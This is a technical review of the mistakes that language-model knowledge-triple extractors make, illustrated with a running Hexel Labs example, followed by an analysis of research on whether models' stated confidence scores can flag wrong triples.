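Prompted and trained extractors make the same few kinds of mistake. Each could occur with the Hexel Labs passage, "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011. Her brother Tomas is its chief engineer."

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | No triple records that Orla and Tomas are siblings |
| Wrong attribution | (Orla Venn, chief engineer of, Hexel Labs) |
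| Wrong predicate | (Tomas, founded, Hexel Labs) |
| Invented value | (Hexel Labs, number of employees, 40) |
| Merged fact | (Orla Venn, founded, Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011) |
| Malformed output | A list that breaks off halfway through a triple |

Published error rates range from about 2% to more than 90% of a model's output, largely because researchers gave their models different texts and counted different things as mistakes.

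### Omitted facts

An omission is a fact that the text states and the extractor doesn't return. Counting omissions requires a list of every fact the extractor should have found, which many studies lack. Lin and colleagues had one because their 500 documents came from Re-DocRED, a relabelled version of the DocRED benchmark. They tested five extractors: four models, run in September 2026, and a version of one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, that reasoned before answering. They prompted the extractors for facts, entities, supporting sentences and confidence values.

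| Extractor | Triples per document | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 18 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The precision figures leave out triples whose subject or object didn't correspond to any entity in the gold labels.

All five extractors returned too few triples. The documents average 35 gold facts each, but no extractor averaged more than about 20 triples per document. Even if each of Claude Sonnet 5's 8,413 triples had matched a different gold fact, its recall would have been only 49%. Wrong triples account for the rest of the shortfall.

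The extractors also tended to miss the same facts. If their misses had been independent, the five together would have found about 62% of the gold facts, but they found only 35%. Some facts therefore seem to be hard for all of these models to extract, or to be ones they all leave out as unimportant.

Rereading the text recovered few of the missing facts. When Lin and colleagues repeated the extraction on 50 documents, which would contain about 1,730 gold facts at the benchmark's average, they found only 54 more. The two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-27B, found 15 when shown random stretches of each document and five when shown stretches that the first extraction had covered thinly. That difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that the missing facts are mostly in passages the model skipped. A program with fixed rules added 193 gold facts to GPT-4.1's output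 and 245 to Qwen's, along with more triples that were wrong or that the researchers couldn't match to the gold labels.

Long inputs make omissions more likely. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, found that models often left out important facts when they processed whole pages of an annual report, regardless of their official input limits. The researchers therefore gave the models five sentences at a time.

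A trained extractor can also learn to omit facts when its training data has gaps. In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 140-million-parameter model to extract seven details about people, such as birth dates and aliases, from Wikipedia abstracts. The training records came from DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia, and often lacked facts that the abstracts state. After an annotator corrected a set of these records, the researchers trained a new version of the model on them. On 600 test abstracts, the new version missed an average of 50 facts, compared with 160 for the original. Its wrong triples rose only from 27 to 33.

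### Wrong attribution

A wrong attribution joins parts that all occur in the text but don't belong together. An extractor that gives Orla her brother's job has probably misread "her brother" and attached the job to the subject of the previous sentence. One of the models in *Kastor* returned Jeremy Larroux as the alias, instead of Laylow, for an abstract that begins "Jeremy Larroux (born 1993), better known as Laylow".

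An extractor can also find the right two entities but reverse them, as in (Hexel Labs, founded, Orla Venn). A check on entity types catches that triple, but not a reversal where subject and object have the same type, as with parent and child or cause and effect. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe such an error in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. Their system, DualGraph, writes research reports and stores what it has read as a knowledge graph. In one triple, misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media worsens legal barriers for transgender people. This reversed cause and effect, and DualGraph corrected the triple after finding more evidence.

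### Background mentions

Another kind of wrong attribution occurs in long documents, when the model mistakes a background detail for part of the main event. For example, a report on one cyberattack may describe older attacks for comparison. The model may correctly name a software vulnerability from an older attack but link it to the new one.

Qian measured how often this happens, using 315 reports on 354 hacking campaigns. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had to list the hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques in each report. Most of the study therefore grades single entities instead of full triples, but each answer implies a relation, such as that the attackers used the vulnerability. The gold labels contain only the main entities of each campaign. The results for the 93 test reports were as follows.

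| Entities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking groups | 0.28 to 0.34 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Attack techniques | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.81 |

The models found most of the gold entities but also returned many others. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the gold labels never included more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more expensive model that Qian ran for comparison, did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90.

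To find out what the extra entities were, Qian had language models label a sample of 360 extracted items. Two models from companies with no model under test judged whether each item appeared in the report, whether it belonged to the attack in question and whether the relation was right. A third model settled 36 disagreements, and a fixed rule decided 27 borderline cases. The sample deliberately included every item that seemed to have no basis in the text, so Qian weighted the results to correct for their overrepresentation.

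| Label | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| Background mention | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack but not in the gold labels | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| In the gold labels but judged irrelevant to the attack | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 0.4% |
| Relevant but with the wrong relation | 0.2% |

Qian presents these figures as shares of the errors, but they add up to 100% only if the correct items are included. Background mentions make up about 73% of the errors alone. They were also the largest group, at 51%, in a smaller test on 30 newer reports.

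The labels are less certain than the precision of the percentages implies. On whether an item belonged to the attack, the two labelling models had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.68, or 0.79 without the borderline cases. No person checked the labels, and the models could both be wrong even where they agree. The 1.2% is a minimum, because the program that looked for each item in the report was deliberately lenient. Still, background mentions outnumber unsupported items by more than 50 to one, so moderate labelling errors would not change which is more common.

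Clearer instructions solved only part of the problem. When Qian told the models to return only the main entities, the average F1 for hacking groups rose by 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.17 for GLM-5.3-Flash, but for vulnerabilities it rose by less than 0.02. Limiting DeepSeek to three answers reduced its wrong answers on vulnerabilities and raised its precision from 0.06 to 0.38, but it didn't get better at choosing the right ones, and its average F1 was almost unchanged.

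Background mentions are more harmful in a knowledge graph than in a list, because every irrelevant entity creates a false link. When Qian compared the models' triples with a gold-standard graph, F1 was only 0.05 to 0.33.

### Wrong predicates

In a wrong-predicate error, the subject and object are right but the relation between them is not. Some of these errors would mislead any reader, such as the claim that Tomas founded Hexel Labs. Others occur because the schema has two predicates that mean almost the same thing. Lin and colleagues looked at 48 errors in which GPT-4.1 used the general location predicate. In 30 of them, the gold label was a separate predicate for being located in an administrative area. A model given only the definitions may not be able to tell which predicate the annotators preferred.

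A predicate can also be wrong only because the schema doesn't include it. In an example from Wesslund and colleagues, the text describes a company's net cash as "largely driven by investing activities". The triple (Net cash, driven by, investing activities) is faithful to that sentence but counts as an error because "driven by" isn't a permitted predicate. With a schema hand-written from Volvo's annual report, 7.3% of the triples Llama 4 Maverick extracted from that report used predicates outside the schema. On a report from another company, Elekta, the share was 10.6%. All of Gemini 2.5 Flash's triples followed the schema.

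Llama's rate of schema violations fell to zero when Gemini generated a separate schema for each report. Gemini built each schema by adding whatever predicates seemed necessary for that report, so the extracted triples could be expected to fit. Fewer violations therefore don't necessarily mean that more triples were true.

About half of the errors that Lin and colleagues found are wrong relations, subjects or objects. They classify the other half as spurious, including 2,467 of Qwen3.5-27B's 5,039 wrong triples and 3,014 of GPT-4.1's 5,850. A spurious triple may be invented, or it may be a fact that the text supports but the annotators left out.

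### Invented values

An invented value is one that the text doesn't support, whether or not it is true, such as the headcount of 40 for Hexel Labs. Ringwald and colleagues separate values with no basis in the text from values that add unsupported detail to something in it. One of their models gave the voice actress Marguerite Kathryn Flecknoe a birth year of 1944, although her abstract contains no birth year. For Peter Woon, whose abstract gives the date of death only as "May 2014", a model returned 14 May 2014. This second kind is harder to notice because most of the value is right.

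One likely cause is that the model has learned to fill every field in the output format. Ringwald and colleagues trained one version of their model only on records with every required field, and another on records with many different combinations of fields. On the 600 test abstracts, the version trained only on complete records averaged 198 wrong triples, and the other averaged 27. Most of the 198 were values from the wrong part of the text, but many were invented. A prompt that lists a headcount field for every company might have a similar effect on a large language model, though this experiment didn't test prompted models.

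A model may also add a value that it learned in training and that the text doesn't state, such as a company's headcount. Gold labels sometimes reward this. In seven of Qian's reports, the text gives only the codename of a hacking operation, such as "Operation Armageddon", but the gold label is the name of the group behind it. A model can match that label only by using outside knowledge, and a strict check against the text would count its answer as an error.

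Wesslund and colleagues measured how often the subject or object of a triple was missing from the five sentences the model had read. They tested all eight combinations of two models, two kinds of schema and two annual reports. Missing subjects were more common than missing objects in six combinations, and neither occurred in the other two. The highest rates were 4.2% for subjects and 1.3% for objects.

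The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the style of financial reports. Passive sentences often leave out who did something, so the model has to supply a subject, while objects are more often amounts or dates that it can copy from the text. In one of their examples, the text gives a net cash figure without naming the company, and the triple's subject is "The Group". Their explanation is plausible but untested. Some of these subjects may also be right, as in this example, since the report is about the group even if the five sentences don't mention it.

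The low rates depend heavily on how the researchers looked for missing names. For Gemini on the Volvo report, an exact text search failed to find 65.2% of the subjects. Most of these were false alarms, often because Gemini had correctly replaced a pronoun with a name. When a second language model reviewed every failed search, the rate fell to 1.6%. The researchers checked ten of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. But even if the second model were wrong a quarter of the time, a check of ten decisions would find no errors about once in 18 tries, so the true rate could differ noticeably from 1.6%.

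### Merged, split and badly cut facts

Some extractors combine things that are separate in the text. A model in *Kastor* produced the birth name "Stephen Ann Kennedy" from an abstract about Stephen Edward Smith, the husband of Jean Ann Kennedy. Merging two entities can do more damage than getting one value wrong, because every triple about either of them may then be false. If a system treated Hexel Labs and a supplier called Hexel as one company, it would list the founders and employees of both under that company.

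The risk grows when a graph combines many documents. Lin and colleagues built such graphs from the output of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1, and used GPT-4.1-mini to match each entity to a Wikipedia page. About 83% to 84% of these links were correct according to the benchmark. The share of wrong facts rose from 58% to 67% for Qwen and from 69% to 76% for GPT-4.1, although mistakes in the benchmark's own links account for some of the increase. More than a quarter of the wrong facts now contained two or more errors, most often a wrong link and a wrong relation.

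The opposite mistake is to record one entity under two names. Security companies use both Winnti Group and APT41 for the same hackers, and a grader that accepts only one name marks a correct answer wrong if it uses the other. Accepting aliases raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average F1 for hacking groups by 0.15 in Qian's test.

Keeping the source text can make up for details lost in splitting sentences into triples. In *Beyond Chunks and Graphs*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2025) answer questions by searching a collection of triples, each linked to its source passage so that the model can look up the missing details.

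An extractor may also find the right part of the text but copy too much or too little of it. *Kastor* has examples of both, including "Mariano Garchitorena", which leaves out the "y Chereau" at the end of the full name. Whether a shortened name matters depends on its use, but with longer passages, where the extract starts and stops can change the meaning. In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models find the causes of accidents in 530 reports from American construction sites. In one report, loose tools hit a worker in the back of a van. The gold labels separate the lack of seats and safety belts from the "unsecured work tools", because the first is a problem with protective equipment and the second is a problem with work equipment.

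Most of the models found the general causes but often chose the wrong supporting text or started or ended it in the wrong place. With 30 examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B had an F1 of 0.94 for the circumstances of the work when an answer needed only the right keywords to count as correct, but matching the exact wording was much harder. The two experts who labelled the reports agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.94 before they discussed their differences, so the boundaries were not arbitrary.

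### Malformed output

When a program can't read a model's output, every fact in the document counts as omitted. Of the extractors that Lin and colleagues tested, only the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-27B had this problem often, with 41 failures. The other four failed on six documents at most. Asking for reasoning puts free text before the data, which gives the model more chances to run out of space or depart from the format.

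Smaller errors can affect single values. The models in *Kastor* produced the date "2019-october 2019", repeated part of a name in "Mao Ichimichi Mao", and wrote the "ç" in Françoise in URL encoding. A program can detect the invalid date, but the repeated name looks like any other text.

Sometimes the extractor returns nothing because the provider blocks the request. In one experiment, a company's content filter rejected 15 of Qian's reports, which described cyberattacks. These failures are at least easy to notice, since the program receives no usable answer.

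### Why the error rates differ so much

Four of the studies show how wide the range is.

| Text the model read | Wrong or unsupported output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from web pages | 2.4% of triples | Not measured |
| Annual reports, five sentences at a time | 0% to 4.2% of subjects, 0% to 1.3% of objects | Not measured |
| Wikipedia passages | 47% to 73% of triples | 9% to 22% |
| Full reports on cyberattacks | 66% to 94% of entities | 81% to 98% |

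The 2.4% comes from Shi and colleagues, who examined 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks. They found that 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning or direction. They don't say who judged the triples.

The length of the text explains part of the difference. Before DualGraph extracts any triples, a language model reduces each web page to a summary and a few passages relevant to the search. This removes much of the background material that caused trouble in Qian's reports, but a mistake in the summary could pass into a triple without counting as an extraction error. Qian describes a similar effect of length in earlier research on cyberattacks, where the reported precision of published systems was 83% to 97%. A later audit found that those results came from inputs of 18 to 106 words, and that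 the systems did worse on full reports.

Precision and recall also depend on the length of the gold list. GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 vulnerabilities per report, while Qian's gold labels had at most two, so the model could have high recall but was bound to have low precision. The extractors tested by Lin and colleagues returned 12 to 20 triples per document, while the gold list had about 35 facts, so they were bound to miss many of them. The two studies therefore don't show that models extract facts more freely from threat reports than from Wikipedia.

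Evaluation is stricter when relations must come from a schema. Shi and colleagues let the model word its own relations and checked only whether the evidence supported the resulting triples. Lin and colleagues required the relation that annotators had chosen from a list of 96, and also counted a triple as wrong if the annotators hadn't recorded the fact. Some of the triples that Lin and colleagues marked wrong would have passed Shi and colleagues' test.

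The two studies with the lowest error rates also did not count omissions. Wesslund and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious model can score well on their measures while leaving out many valid triples.

The studies agree more closely on how often a model writes something with no basis in the text. Qian found a rate of 1.2% in a sample, Shi and colleagues found 0.65%, and Wesslund and colleagues found at most a few percent. Models therefore seem to invent content much less often than they choose the wrong name or relation from the text.

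*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from medicine. It compares triples extracted from diabetes research papers by a prompted model, Qwen3-32B, and by a purpose-built model with only 80 million parameters. The small model learned from the papers and from a starter graph with at least 100 or so examples of each relation. Its triples scored 69.8% for factual support, compared with 40.2% for the prompted model's. For whether the relations followed medical usage, the scores were 68.7% and 43.0%.

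Belova and colleagues conclude that people in fields such as medicine and law should avoid graphs generated by language models. Their results support caution, but they compare a small specialized model with a single prompted general model from 2025. The specialized model also had the starter graph to show it how each relation should look. Cleaning the graphs afterwards raised factual support to 76.9% for the specialized model and 55.6% for the general one, narrowing the gap from about 30 percentage points to 21.

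## The view that a model's stated confidence is worth using

Asking the model for a confidence score takes the least extra computation of any way to decide which triples to check. The Hexel Labs prompt adds one field for the score, which requires a few more tokens per triple and no further calls. Any model that follows instructions can supply the score, including commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. Each triple has its own score, so a program can sort the triples by confidence immediately.

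Supporters also expect stated confidence to become more reliable as models improve. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations already contain a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but the confidence they state follows an almost unrelated signal. Better training might connect the two. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence is more than a copy of the token probabilities. It depends mainly on activity just after the answer, which suggests that the model evaluates the finished answer separately from writing it. If so, stated confidence could catch some mistakes that token probabilities miss.

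*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline.

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from question answering, where the model recalls a short answer from memory. In extraction, the model has the passage in its prompt and only has to judge what the passage supports. That may be easier, but a method that works for question answering still needs to be tested on extracted triples.

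### The first tests

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the early case for stated confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Their basic prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" in one reply. Other prompts asked for the probability in a later turn, for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase from a list ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They compared these stated confidences with the agreement among answers resampled over ten runs. ChatGPT's calibration errors were as follows.

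| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten runs | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a later turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Number in a later turn, after an explanation | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses with a number each, top one used | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted with a survey of 123 people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
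| Phrase, converted with graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these figures aren't directly comparable with most others. Within the table, confidence stated in the same reply as the answer did better than confidence estimated from repeated runs on every dataset, with about a tenth of the computation. Asking the model for four guesses improved the results further. That idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

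Better calibration didn't always mean better ranking. On TruthfulQA, asking ChatGPT for four guesses nearly halved its calibration error, but the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better, fell from 0.545 to 0.455.

Some of these findings have held up. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues which also found that asking for several guesses reduces calibration error. The advantage over repeated runs has held up less well, since several later comparisons favour repeated runs. Later work has also revised the finding that explanations don't help.

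### Wording, scale and timing

Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can change the score it gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied this request, for example by replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or a 0 to 1 scale with a 0 to 100% scale. On a measure where higher means more stable, the confidence scores rated 0.913, compared with 0.986 when only the prompt for the answer changed. A user who sets a review threshold under one wording should therefore keep that wording.

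The choice of scale matters too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models give a few round numbers instead of using the full range. A scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 helped little, because the models still gave numbers near the top.

Asking for confidence in a later turn keeps the request from affecting the answer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) does this, asking "How confident are you in your previous answer?" only after the model has finished. A later turn also lets the user present the answer as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two framings, asking either whether "your answer" is correct or whether "the answer" in the user's message is. For an extractor, the second framing would be close to checking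 whether the text supports an extracted fact.

The number also means something different before and after the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) writes the two quantities as

confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Confidence stated before answering estimates whether the model will succeed, while confidence stated afterward estimates whether a particular answer is right. The order of the JSON fields therefore matters. A model writes from left to right, so if the confidence field comes before the subject, the model has to rate a triple it hasn't written yet. In tests with 1,800 questions per domain, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated and more predictive, though the gains were modest except in mathematics.

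A single confidence score for a whole document differs from a score for each triple. If each of 17 triples had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 42%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure which triple to check.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested whether longer reasoning improves the number. They compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The prompt had three steps:

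1. Reason towards an answer.
2. Reason about how likely that answer is to be right.
3. Choose one of ten levels, each with a phrase and a range, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The tables give identical results for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one row is probably a copying error. With either model left out, the reasoning models still did better in 27 of 30 comparisons.

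To see which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of one model's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning kept | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the step about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
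| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Thinking about the question helped much more than thinking about confidence. Considering and rejecting other answers mattered most. This may explain why Tian and colleagues saw no benefit from explanations, since their prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, which is too short to try an alternative.

Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it had finished brought no reliable gain. The reasoning model whose scores the researchers plotted still rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

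Before rating its confidence in a triple about Tomas's job, a model might consider whether "her brother" could mean someone other than Orla's brother. Yoon and colleagues did not test this. Reasoning can also make an extractor's output unreadable, as it sometimes did for Lin and colleagues.

### Comparing a claim with its alternatives

A model may give 60% confidence to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990. At most one can be true, so the numbers are too high. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use such contradictions to correct the score. They attribute them to suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. Their method, DINCO, works as follows:

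1. The model gives an answer and generates several alternatives.
2. It rates each one in a separate prompt. If it saw them together, it could simply make the numbers add up to 1.
3. A small language model trained to detect contradiction and overlap gives each alternative two weights. One reduces the influence of duplicates, and the other reduces the influence of alternatives that could be true alongside the original.
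4. The program divides the original confidence by the weighted total:

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢdᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer, cᵢ the confidence in alternative i, uᵢ its weight for uniqueness and dᵢ its weight for contradiction.

5. The final score is the average of this number and resampling agreement over five runs.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 that Orla is chief engineer of Hexel Labs and, when asked separately, 0.80 that Tomas is. With both weights at 1, Orla's score falls to 0.90/1.70, or 0.53. If Tomas had received only 0.05, the total would be below 1 and Orla's score would stay at 0.90. The method can therefore expose a wrong attribution, but only if the model also gives the right answer substantial confidence. The contradiction weight is essential for predicates such as "sibling", which can have several true objects.

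In most of the experiments, the "stated" confidence was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked if a claim was true. A version using only written numbers had mixed results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Compared with asking for several guesses at once, it lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.338 to 0.161 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.632 to 0.605. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.535 to 0.079 and AUROC rising from 0.566 to 0.697.

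The method also worked on biographies, which the researchers split into separate claims much like triples. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.076. But the model wrote the biographies from memory, and this test again used the probability of "Yes". The method also loses much of the compute advantage of stated confidence, because with 17 triples in a document and five alternatives each, the model would have to rate 85 additional claims.

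### Training a model to give honest numbers

A different approach is to train the model to state better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score, which rewards honesty because it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a triple has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c² = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)²

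which is lowest when c is 0.6. A penalty equal to the plain distance between confidence and outcome would instead reward exaggeration.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A language model writes its confidence as text, so Li and colleagues had to adapt the rule. The model answers a question and begins to state a percentage. At that point, the program reads the probability qᵢ that it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100, scaled so that they add up to 1. It then grades the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) and computes

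loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Training requires only knowing whether each answer was correct, not the right confidence for each question.

They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, which took four minutes on four graphics cards. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and its AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. ECE fell most on the dataset used for training, from 0.480 to 0.041. Results on new datasets varied. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.130, and Ministral 8B's AUROC on one reasoning test was 0.515, close to guessing. The proof identifies the ideal result of training, which a real model may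 not reach.

This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, so it isn't available for every commercial model. *REHEARSE* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule without changing the weights. The model plays a game in which it answers questions, states its confidence and receives a score. Later prompts include a summary of its record.

Either method could use graded triples instead of questions. The grades would need to be accurate, however, because a true triple that annotators overlooked would count as wrong and train the model to give low confidence to facts the text supports.

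### Confidence for individual evidence triples

*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to extraction by having a model score triples one at a time. The task is still question answering, since the model recalls the triples from memory. When asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first, the model writes a triple for each director's first award, gives each triple a confidence from 0.00 to 1.00, and then states its answer with a confidence on the same scale. One model correctly named Kurosawa but had the wrong year for his first award. A low score on that triple would reveal the mistake, which could go unnoticed if the model scored only its answer.

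The researchers tested this on 1,000 Japanese questions and compared it with asking for one score for the whole chain of reasoning. They again measured ranking by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

| Model | ECE, whole chain | ECE, each triple | Ranking, whole chain | Ranking, each triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.295 | 0.297 | 0.728 | 0.791 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.712 | 0.710 |
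| Phi-4 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.574 |

Ishii and colleagues conclude that scoring each triple improves both calibration and ranking. The table only partly supports this for stated confidence, since calibration barely changed or got worse and ranking clearly improved for just one model. Their larger gains came from measuring agreement across repeated samples. For all three models, confidence stated in phrases ranked triples worse than confidence stated in numbers.

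Asking the models to score their triples also made their scores for the final answer better calibrated. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE for answers fell from 0.326 to 0.240, though the other two models improved by only 0.014. In a small trial of 120 questions, splitting the work into separate steps lowered the ranking measure for answers from 0.848 to 0.722. This result, like ChatGPT's results in 2023, favours asking for everything in one output.

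### Multiplying a stated score by evidence weights

Some extraction systems adjust the stated number with other information. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, describe one in which several model calls divide the work. One extracts triples with confidence scores. Another finds the supporting sentences, labels the support as explicit, implicit or inferred, and rates its strength from 0 to 1. An optional step compares the triple with earlier ones. The program then computes

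final score = stated confidence × type weight × evidence strength + adjustment

The type weight is 1.0 for explicit support, 0.85 for implicit and 0.7 for inferred. The adjustment is +0.15 if earlier triples support the new one, +0.10 if it refines them, −0.30 if they contradict it and 0 if it is new. Triples scoring at least 0.7 go on to the next stage, those below 0.35 are discarded, and three model-based agents vote on the rest.

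Suppose the model gives Tomas's job a confidence of 0.90. The sentence doesn't name Hexel Labs, so the support is implicit, and its strength might be 0.90. The final score is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.69, so the triple goes to a vote. This is sensible because the fact depends on two pronouns.

However, the result is not a probability, because the published formula doesn't keep scores between 0 and 1. A triple with a confidence of 0.95, perfect explicit support and agreement from earlier triples scores 1.10, and a weak triple that earlier ones contradict can score below zero.

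Capping the score between 0 and 1 wouldn't solve the problem. Multiplying probabilities is valid when each factor is the chance of a further condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Here, the stated confidence and the evidence strength both reflect a reading of the same text, so their product can penalize the same doubt twice. The product also can't exceed the stated confidence, even when the evidence is good, because no factor is above 1. Suppose a triple has a 90% chance of being right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If explicit support is three times as common for right triples as for wrong ones, then under Bayes' rule finding it should raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%, but the formula gives 90% at best.

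The product may still rank triples well enough to decide which to review first. Bykampadi and colleagues don't report testing its ranking or its calibration. On 100 scientific abstracts, their full system raised the strict F1 for triples from 0.106 to 0.156. Adding only the steps that find and verify evidence raised it to 0.107, so most of the gain came from the later review by other model calls. Grading a sample of triples at each score would show, for example, how often a triple scored 0.7 is correct.

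### What recalibration can and can't fix

The most common objection to stated confidence is that the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. Xiong and colleagues found that they mostly fall between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and Qian saw the same narrow range in extraction. Supporters can reply that a biased score is still usable if users know what it corresponds to, just as they can easily correct for a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high.

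Recalibration makes this correction with labelled data. One method, temperature scaling, fits a single number β and replaces each confidence p with

p′ = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

A β below 1 moves high scores towards 0.5. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence in question answering from 0.512 to 0.187 for Gemma 2 27B and from 0.406 to 0.084 for Llama 3 70B.

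Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. This is a drawback for extraction because some extractors get most triples wrong, so their scores should average below 0.5. Platt scaling can make that change because it fits a second number. A table of the measured accuracy at each stated score also works.

Suppose a user grades 200 triples. Of the 120 with a stated confidence of 0.95, 96 are right, and of the 80 with 0.90, 40 are right. The user can then read 0.95 as 0.80 and 0.90 as 0.50. The original scores were much too high and only 0.05 apart, but they still separated more accurate triples from less accurate ones. Checking only the 80 lower-scoring triples would catch 40 of the 64 errors with 40% of the work of checking all 200.

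Confidence scores can be useful even when they cluster around a few values. When Yoon and colleagues removed hedges from a model's reasoning, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, yet its AUROC rose because most answers at 95% were right and most at 65% were wrong.

But recalibration can't separate triples with the same score. It applies one function to the stated number, so two triples tied at 0.90, such as Hexel Labs' founding place and the false claim about Orla's job, stay tied. If the user could check only 40 of the 80 triples at that score, they would have to pick at random and would catch about 20 of the 40 errors. An increasing function, such as temperature scaling, also keeps all the other scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

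Separating triples that have the same stated confidence requires other information, such as the predicate, the supporting sentence or the result of another run. For example, a user could recalibrate each predicate separately, changing a 0.90 to 0.80 for a founding place and to 0.40 for a job. That would require enough graded triples for every predicate, and the new score would no longer be the confidence the model stated.

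## The view that confidence should be measured from token probabilities or repeated runs

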